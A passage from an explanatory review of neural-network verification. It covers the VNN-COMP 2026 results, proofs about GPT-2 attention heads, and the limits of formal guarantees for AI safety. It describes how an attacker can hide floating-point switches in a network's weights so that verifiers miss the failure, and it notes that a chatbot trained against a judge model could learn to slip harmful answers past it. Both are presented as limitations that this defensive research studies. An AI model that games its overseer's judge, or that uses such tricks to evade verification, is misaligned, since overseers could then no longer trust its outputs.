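| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the standard CNN-7 misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered photographs, and the verifier can certify barely a third of all the images. Even if every image on which the verifier timed out is safe, the share of safe images is only 36.83%. That is less than half the 75.28% accuracy of the best RobustBench model under AutoAttack, although a stronger attack might lower that figure.

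In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (about 5%) timed out. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the timeouts make it unclear whether the wide network is better than the standard one. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but if all its timeouts are safe, its true share is 74.61%, against at most 72.62% for the standard network. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because a better network has little practical value if nobody can establish its guarantee in a reasonable time.

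### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing doesn't need bounds on the network. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, the majority vote is the same for every image within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies as a sloth. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so for a CIFAR-10 image this radius covers any change of up to 3/255 per pixel value. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 pixel values, it covers less than 0.5/255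 per value if they all change. The method only needs to run the network normally, so it works on models that are too large for bound propagation. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote instead of the network itself, each answer takes many runs, and there is a small chance that the sample was misleading.

Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include another statistical method, conformal prediction. NNV's developers say conformal prediction scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

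### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit, in 24 groups called benchmarks. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows the top four and a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple.

| Tool | Score | Questions solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
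|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 93.8% of the questions. Almost a third of the questions (1,080) come from one benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without that benchmark, it solved 90.9%. It had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues listed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

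Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding system, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, linear and integer programming, α-CROWN's slope optimisation and a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". It came within 3% of the winner's score, and the organisers recorded no wrong answer from it. One of the developers, Stanley Bak, also co-wrote the competition report and proposed several of the benchmarks, which may have helped, although the organisers ran every tool themselves. The result is good evidence that an AI coding system can assemble published techniques into a competitive verifier under expert direction, but weaker evidence that it can find better techniques, since the tool's components are mostly known.

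SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So a basic attack is enough for most of the violated properties, and more complex methods mainly help with proofs. But the gap in proofs overstates the value of those methods, because several benchmarks leave out questions that CROWN can answer. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 questions.

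Verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. In 2017, some checks ran for days or never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

### What counts as a large network

The number of parameters (weights and constants) says little about how hard a network is to verify. The results below are for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
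|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

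The largest network, VGG-16, is one of the easiest in the table to verify, partly because some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change, though others let every pixel change. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The rest of the layer's units keep fixed values and need no relaxation. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero.

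The traffic-sign classifiers are difficult to verify for another reason. Most of their weights can only be −1 or 1, and their units' outputs jump between values instead of rising gradually. All 36 answers from the tools were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

The two vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16 but are much harder to verify. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. The developers kept these two to only two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to bound. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow changes of only 1/255 per pixel. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 verification questions unresolved.

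A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result, and ACT finished tenth overall. The benchmark's developers had removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Until someone independently confirms ACT's answers, 123 seems the safer count of the properties that verifiers can prove here.

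Memory also limits the size of model that can be verified. A backward pass between two layers of 100,000 units can need a table of 10 billion coefficients, which takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest graphics processor in the competition had 24 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that standard tools keep these tables on a single processor, and adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide them among several processors. Tools can then compute bounds for larger networks, but the bounds are no tighter, and they still get looser with every layer.

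### Language models

In the competition's language benchmark, tools verify only the last and smallest part of a system. A language model, which is not verified, first turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then classifies the list, for example to detect that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The input region is a box that contains the lists for many rewordings of one sentence. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the language model might not produce from any sentence.

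Verifying the language model means bounding its attention layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and for every token, a head computes how much weight to give each token it can draw on. It calculates scores by multiplying lists of numbers that both depend on the input, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Linear bounds approximate such products poorly, and boxes don't include the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on the weights of three tokens are [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3]. Taken separately, the intervals allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the first and third weights total at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4, and the first token always gets the most weight.

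*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines this condition with zonotopes that keep the products exactly. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a network do, usually one input at a time. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head keeps its main target when every number in the tokens' embeddings (the lists that represent them) can change slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence. At 0.001 they certified the first head on 95% of the sentences, and at 0.002 they could certify neither head.

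Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour, so each region contains no text other than the original sentence. The proof rules out a sudden change in the head's behaviour very close to that sentence, but it does not cover a sentence with even one different word.

Beyond the first layer, the guarantees are also less rigorous. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds a margin for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a proven formula for this margin, but they normally use a smaller one, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a toy model with four layers, the proven margin was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is evidence but not proof. Their claim to the first end-to-end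 verification of a model with 124 million parameters depends on the same estimate. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases in about 45 minutes per input, while attacks failed to break 90.9%.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows larger changes but examines one layer at a time. Interpretability researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of a language model, then describe the model using the features active in the imitation. The paper uses a verifier to bound how far the two can differ. For one imitation in GPT-2's layer 1, it typically proves that no number differs by more than 1, which is about as much as the model's own activity changes under adversarial inputs. The bound grows in later layers, but so does the difference that attacks find, so loose bounds are not the only reason for the growth. Training the imitation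 with the verifier's bounds, much as Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers, reduced the bound in layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay among the top 20.

The input regions for these proofs come from running the model on altered sentences and enclosing the resulting activity at each layer, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" and so cannot carry a set of sentences through the whole network. An untested sentence could therefore produce activity outside the region.

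Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint in which the NeuralSAT team works towards verifying large GPT models. But some openly available models have a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. The proofs about GPT-2 also cover only a single pass through the network, while an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it.

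Tighter bounds alone would not produce the guarantees that users of a language model might want, because the properties often do not hold. In tests, replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21% of the time. Even a perfect verifier would often find that the prediction does not survive every such replacement.

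## What can a completed proof still miss?

A completed proof covers one region of inputs, one property of the outputs and one mathematical function. The model can still fail on an input outside that region, or in a way that the property permits. The deployed program may compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof, and the verifier may contain a bug.

### Inputs outside the region

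Most proofs about image classifiers cover small neighbourhoods of chosen test images. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in 2017 that nobody can list all the points near which the classifier's answer should stay constant, because nobody can foresee every image users will send. A proof that covers changes of up to 2/255 per pixel in one photograph of a sloth usually won't cover a second photograph taken a moment later, because at least one pixel will have changed by more than that.

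Certified accuracy provides some information about new photographs. If a verifier certifies 66% of 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that it could certify at least 64.8% of all images from the same source. The bound doesn't identify which ones, but a service could find out by running the verifier on each image as it arrives, as Wong and Kolter proposed. Certifying an image proves that no small change to it would alter the model's answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the service has no label to check it against.

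Goodfellow and Papernot also object that the neighbourhoods are much smaller than the region in which the answer should stay the same. A sloth is still a sloth when the camera moves, even though many pixels change by far more than 2/255. Ladner and colleagues describe some benchmarks that use more natural changes, but these also have limits. One covers camera movements in indoor scenes, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another feeds the output of a network that draws slanted versions of a handwritten digit into a digit classifier, and verifies the two networks together. The proof covers only the slanted digits that the first network can draw within a set range, which may not include a real slanted digit.

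### Global robustness

A global guarantee requires that no small change alters the answer for any input in a large region, ideally the whole input space, so it does not depend on a choice of test images. No useful classifier can meet this requirement literally, because every classifier that switches between answers has pairs of points that get different answers, however small the allowed change. For example, suppose the output y of the small network with two ReLU units is the score for class A, and class B always scores 1. At (0.501, 0), y is 1.002 and the answer is A, while at (0.499, 0), y is 0.998 and the answer is B.

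Athavale and colleagues take into account the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. An existing definition of robustness requires that an answer with confidence above a threshold τ never change under a small change to the input. Their weaker definition forbids only a switch from one confident answer to another. It suits systems that send uncertain answers to a person for review.

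With two classes, confidence above τ requires a gap of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) between the scores, which is 0.405 for τ = 0.6. In the example, A is a confident answer when y exceeds 1.405, and B is when y is below 0.595. Changing each input by at most ε changes y by at most 2ε. The older definition therefore holds for changes of up to 0.2 per input, and the weaker one for changes of up to 0.4.

Global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness because the verifier has to consider pairs of inputs. If it bounds the small network's two outputs separately, each lies in [0, 3], so they could differ by 3 even when the inputs are almost identical. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, passes both inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between their values at every layer. On the small network, each sum differs by at most 2ε between the two inputs and a ReLU never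 enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 4ε.

Researchers had evaluated an earlier tool only on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The table shows the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each definition within two hours, for changes of up to 0.001 per input. The researchers did not try thresholds below 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Older definition | Weaker definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
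| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ACAS Xu proofs in the table took almost the full two hours each, although three of the network's five inputs could vary only over a narrow range. The activity-recognition proofs covered the whole input space and took 1.4 and 11 seconds. The activity-recognition network may be easier to verify because its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights. TwoSafe found a counterexample to the weaker definition at τ = 0.6 with changes of up to 0.01.

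A globally robust network can still give wrong answers. For example, a network that labels every image a race car with 99% confidence satisfies both definitions.

### Properties that permit a failure

One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the right object after every allowed change to the image. A detector that also reported ten pedestrians who were not there would satisfy it, and a car that relied on this detector might brake for no reason.

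The competition's language benchmark has a larger gap between what the property covers and what it is meant to ensure. Ladner and colleagues explain that recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The benchmark covers only the small classifier that should recognise such a question. Even there, a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box the tools verify. The property also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, so the proof would still be valid if the chatbot recognised the question and then claimed to be human.

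Proving that a chatbot is never harmful or dishonest would require a formal definition of those words, which may not exist. Seshia and colleagues write that specifying a learned component is hard and "perhaps even impossible" if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits.

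A second model could judge what is harmful, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues. A verifier might then try to prove that the judge never flags the chatbot's answers. But the judge is also a learned model and makes errors, so the proof would not rule out a harmful answer that the judge misclassifies as harmless. A chatbot trained to avoid being flagged could learn to produce such answers.

Seshia and colleagues prefer a rule that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. This rule needs no definition of a pedestrian, but the car still has to measure the distances with its sensors. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the measured distances can satisfy the rule even when the car hits that person. A car that never moves also satisfies the rule, so the developers would have to specify separately that it should reach its destination.

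### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

Most verifiers reason about a network with exact real numbers, but computers round. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. A computer that works from left to right in single precision therefore finds that

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

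Evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, but 0 in single precision, which keeps 24. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

An attacker can use this difference to hide a failure from a verifier. For example, the attacker could add 3 · (1 − d) to the small network's output, where d is computed as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In exact arithmetic, d is 1 and the extra term is zero, so the maximum of y is still 2 and a proof that y never exceeds 2.5 is correct. In single precision, evaluated from left to right, d is 0 and the extra term is 3, so the output exceeds 2.5 at every point in the square.

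Szász and colleagues built hidden switches of this kind into a digit classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. Two versions of the network detect the precision of the arithmetic, one reacting to 32 bits and the other to 64. Three more detect the order of addition. The one hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number such as 2^24, and then subtracts it. The result is 512 in that order, but 0 if the large number comes first, because rounding then removes every 1.

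The order in which real software adds numbers depends on the library, the processor and the number of images it processes at once. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one of the networks was 98.11% accurate when given ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when given one at a time. A developer who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A verifier that covered every possible numerical precision and order of operations would have certified none of them.

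| Switch reacts to | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| A precision the verifier did not use | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The configurations included several versions of β-CROWN, a method used in the competition's winning tool. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder switch to luck, since those verifiers are not guaranteed to cover every order.

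The switch that is hardest to detect never turned on in any of the eight software and hardware settings that Szász and colleagues tried, so missing it matters less in practice. They still want verifiers to detect it, because it is very hard to work out which orders of operations a complex system might use. The precision result is more worrying, since an attacker only has to know that the buyer will verify the network at one precision and run it at another.

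These attacks require an attacker who can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can also exploit an ordinary trained network by choosing its inputs. They adjusted an image's brightness until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove its neighbourhood safe. They then took the image in that neighbourhood that came closest to a wrong answer and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors made the network misclassify it. This produced an adversarial example in a region that the verifier had certified as free of them. Such failures lie so close to the boundary between two answers that ordinary users would almost never encounter one, but an attacker can search for them.

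### Matching the proof to the program

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for a deployed program if the verifier follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. But this requires the program to always add in the same order, which parallel hardware often does not do. Developers would also need a new proof whenever a change of processor, library or batch size affected the arithmetic.

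Covering every order of addition exactly would probably take too much computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, do not always find it.

A cruder bound from numerical analysis avoids the search. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the total rounding error is at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^-24 in single precision. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the bound is about 4, so a verifier that included it would return "unknown" for the altered small network instead of proving the limit of 2.5. The bound is tiny for ordinary weights, but it grows through the layers. It also covers only sums, and some libraries compute convolutions with a different formula that would need its own bound.

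With fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in the available memory, so rounding happens only at known steps and by a known amount. However, the rounded network is a different function and needs its own proof. According to Debbas and colleagues, exact methods for verifying such networks take a lot of computation and scale poorly. Their zonotope bounds on the difference between the original and rounded networks are faster to calculate. If a verifier has proved that the original output never exceeds 2.4, and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1, the rounded network satisfies the limit of 2.5.

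### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. For the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, had 955. Two established tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, had 94 and 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The count combines false proofs with "violated" answers that lacked a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT may have proved far fewer than 94 false properties. The count could also miss false proofs, because a wrong "holds" is usually detected only when another tool finds a counterexample.

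A benchmark with answers known in advance avoids this problem. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and correct ones almost everywhere around them, so attacks rarely find those points. Its 26 networks contain 206 of these hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that returns "holds" for a region containing one must have a bug. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, another established verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark in which every property was false.

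If every property in a benchmark is false, the benchmark can't detect a verifier that wrongly reports violations. The competition's logic-puzzle networks test for both false violations and false proofs, because they come from 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables.

Developers can also compare a verifier's bounds with ordinary runs of the network, as the verifier ACT does automatically. If a verifier gave h1 in the small network an upper bound of 1, a single run at (0.8, 0.3), where h1 is 1.1, would expose the mistake. These tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but, as Dijkstra remarked of testing, cannot show that none remain.

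### Proofs that another program can check

A stricter approach is to make the verifier write down its proof, so that a separate program can check it. For the limit of 2.5 on the small network, the verifier could record the three cases it found by splitting:

| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 · x1 | 2 |

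The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square, that each bound follows from the weights, and that no bound exceeds 2.5. If a bug had made the verifier skip the third case, the checker would find part of the square uncovered. The checker does not need the verifier's code for choosing splits, so it can be a much shorter program with fewer places for a bug. It can also calculate with exact fractions, to avoid accepting a false proof caused by the verifier's rounding errors. However, if the search needed a million cases, there may be a million cases to store and check.

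Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring written proofs for "holds" answers in the competition. The organisers can already use counterexamples to check "violated" answers, and written proofs would let them check "holds" answers too.

Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to confirm the core theorems behind TwoSafe. This guards against mistakes in the method's mathematics, but it doesn't cover the code that implements the method or Gurobi, the commercial program that solves its linear programs. A checker for each individual result would catch errors from either. Neither kind of checking covers the difference between exact arithmetic and the deployed program's arithmetic unless the proof itself includes rounding.

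### Can AI safety rest on proofs?

Some researchers want to extend proofs from a model's outputs to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none can happen. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without such bounds.

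For such a guarantee to make an AI system safe, four premises have to be true:

1. People can write a specification that excludes the harms they care about.
2. They can build a world model that covers the system's relevant effects.
3. A verifier can prove the specification for a capable system in that world model.
4. The real system and the real world behave as the proof assumes.

These premises can hold for a small machine with known equations. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains nine control tasks with two to six variables, such as a position and a speed. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and a network that marks safe states into a single network. The verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety limits, and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. This proof covers the whole range of states instead of neighbourhoods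 of test points. But it applies to the equations, so the guarantee could fail for a real machine with a worn part.

Instead of defining "harm" in general, supporters of formal verification can specify something narrower, such as a limit on a machine's speed or temperature. This works where a few measurable limits cover most of the danger. It works much less well for an assistant that advises millions of people, since the harm depends on what they do with the advice.

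The sharpest disagreement is over the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a system could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Seshia and colleagues had made a similar point in 2017, writing that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables, let alone model every behaviour.

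A few months before Dickson's essay, Dalrymple and colleagues had already written in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. When details are uncertain, the model should allow for more possibilities than can really happen. This is the same idea as enclosing a network's outputs in a larger shape, and it has the same weakness. If the model allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, no moving car is provably safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that such models would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

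One suggestion is to work out which assumptions the proof needs and have the system monitor them as it runs. A proof about a self-driving car might assume that other cars never brake harder than a certain limit, and its guarantee applies only while that assumption holds. Monitoring helps if the system can detect a broken assumption early enough to stop safely. That is plausible for a slow robot in a warehouse, but much less so for software whose effects spread through many people.

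A verifier may also be unable to produce the proof, because current tools prove only narrow properties of parts of small language models. Tegmark describes a workaround in which researchers extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and verify that program. In his example, an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example, and addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a complete specification.

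Some supporters accept most of Dickson's specific points but expect AI systems to make verification much easier. The competition offers some evidence for this, since two developers built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding system. But easier proofs help only with the third premise and don't make a world model more accurate.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He objects that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, and he prefers to study specific threats directly. The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats his talk and Dickson's essay as the two most substantive critiques and defends Guaranteed Safe AI against them.

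A calculation supports the objection about moving the problem. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The upper bound on the overall probability of a catastrophe is then about 1%, and tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would hardly change it. For the overall bound to be close to one in a million, the developers need evidence that the world model is almost certainly right about everything the proof depends on.

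Learned world models are unlikely to supply this evidence on their own. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes renewed interest in giving AI systems an internal representation of the world. A representation learned from data can be accurate on average and still be wrong about rare situations, like the classifiers that the proofs were meant to improve on. Testing it would have the same limits as testing a classifier. A system that searches for plans that score well in its world model may favour situations where the model is wrong, much as an attack on a classifier searches for inputs that it gets wrong.

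## Should methods of testing and verification be standardised?

Standardisation makes results easier to compare and repeat, but it can lock in a weak test. Whether to standardise therefore depends on what the standard would cover. A shared file format stays useful as testing methods improve, whereas a fixed attack becomes less informative once developers have tuned their models to withstand it.

### What a standard can fix

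Goodfellow and Papernot argued early for shared tools. If a researcher attacks a new defence with their own version of a known attack and accuracy stays high, the defence may be strong or the attack code may be faulty. If everyone uses the same code, one person who finds a fault can correct it for all. Goodfellow and Papernot add that published results are comparable only if researchers used the same version of the shared library in similar computing environments.

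Without a common test, the same defence can receive different scores, as PixelDefend did. A common test can also expose weak defences. AutoAttack, for example, measured lower accuracy than had been reported for almost every model it was tried on. An auditor can repeat a common test without relying on the model developer's own code.

These benefits come from different kinds of standard.

| What the standard fixes | Example | What it leaves open |
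|---|---|---|
| The tool | AutoAttack | Whether another attack would succeed |
| The file format | One format for all specifications | Which property to check |
| The property | No change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the answer | Whether that property matters in use |
| The reporting | Every score comes with the attack and its budget | Whether the score is good enough |
| The pass mark | Certified accuracy of at least 65% | Whether 65% is safe enough for the product |

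A pass mark means little unless the standard also specifies the property to be checked, since any network would pass more easily with perturbations limited to 1/255 than to 8/255. A regulator who sets a minimum robust accuracy also has to specify how strong the attack must be, because a weak attack finds fewer failures and makes the minimum easier to reach. If the minimum is for certified accuracy instead, the regulator could let developers use any verifier, as long as someone can check that its proofs are sound. Developers would gain nothing from choosing a weak verifier, because it would prove fewer images safe.

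### The rules of the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, is the field's most developed attempt at standardisation. It fixes the formats, hardware and scoring, but each team enters its own tool. The competition uses ONNX, a file format that many machine-learning programs can read, for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications.

The organisers install and run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues list three choices for 2026: 64 virtual processors with no graphics processor, 32 with a fairly recent graphics processor, or eight with an older one. Ten of the 13 tools used the 32-processor option. Equal cost is a reasonable definition of fairness, since buyers also have budgets, but it favours methods that suit the machines on offer. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time, which ranged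 from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjust the time limits to account for it.

The scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so a tool that is right with probability p can expect

10p − 150(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p exceeds 93.75%, and a less certain tool does better to answer "unknown".

The total scores do not show progress from year to year. Since the best tool on each benchmark always gets 100, the scores would stay the same if every tool doubled its points. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress over time.

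### When contradictory answers both counted as correct

Before 2026, the competition accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification's constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. The organisers wanted to allow for rounding, but the tolerance changed the property being checked.

A tolerance can let two verifiers give opposite answers and both be right. In the small network with two ReLU units, the output y never exceeds 2 within the input region. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one verifier correctly proves this limit and answers "holds". Another answers "violated" and returns the point (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002. That point counts as a counterexample because it lies outside the input region only by the tolerance.

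Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, so the organisers would reject this point. They then run the network on each submitted input, using fixed versions of the software, and check the output. If the output also breaks the limit exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that answered "holds" was wrong.

The organisers still allow some tolerance in the output. Suppose a tool submits (1, 0) because its rounding gives y = 2.0000002, while the organisers' run gives exactly 2. The input is valid, and the output misses a violation by less than 0.0001. The organisers classify this answer as "correct with tolerance" and penalise neither this tool nor one that answered "holds".

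Contradictory answers can both avoid a penalty in borderline cases. It is less clear whether both earn points, because Ladner and colleagues first write that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score, then that counterexamples within the tolerance received full points. They call the rule a compromise because even the organisers' run involves rounding. Standardising the software makes the verdict repeatable, but the network could still give a different output on the buyer's hardware.

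Strict checking can also penalise a tool for how it presents its evidence. The developer of Agate, the tool with the most incorrect results, attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for submission, so some of its "violated" answers may have been right. Requiring a valid counterexample is still sensible, since a user can't check a violation without one.

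### What VNN-LIB 2.0 fixed

A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the limit of 2.5 on the small network, it would state that both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that y is greater than 2.5. If no input satisfies all these conditions, the limit holds.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes four faults in the first version of the format and how the new version addresses them.

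The first fault was that the format had no written grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, so the tools accepted incompatible variants. The new version has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

The old format also allowed only one network with one input list and one output list. This made it hard to state that raising x1 never lowers the small network's output. The property holds because both sums rise with x1, but stating it requires two runs of the network with the same x2 and different values of x1. Users had to merge two copies into a single larger network. The verifier then checked a file that nobody would deploy, and it could not detect that the two halves were identical, so it calculated the same bounds twice. In the new format, the user declares two networks and marks them as equal. Another mark covers networks with the same structure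 but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

The third fault was that users could not specify whether the verifier should use exact or rounded arithmetic. The new format requires a number type for every input and output. An earlier example added to the small network a term that is zero in exact arithmetic but 3 in single precision. The limit of 2.5 holds for that network with the type "real" but fails with "float32" (single precision). A user who chooses "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed program.

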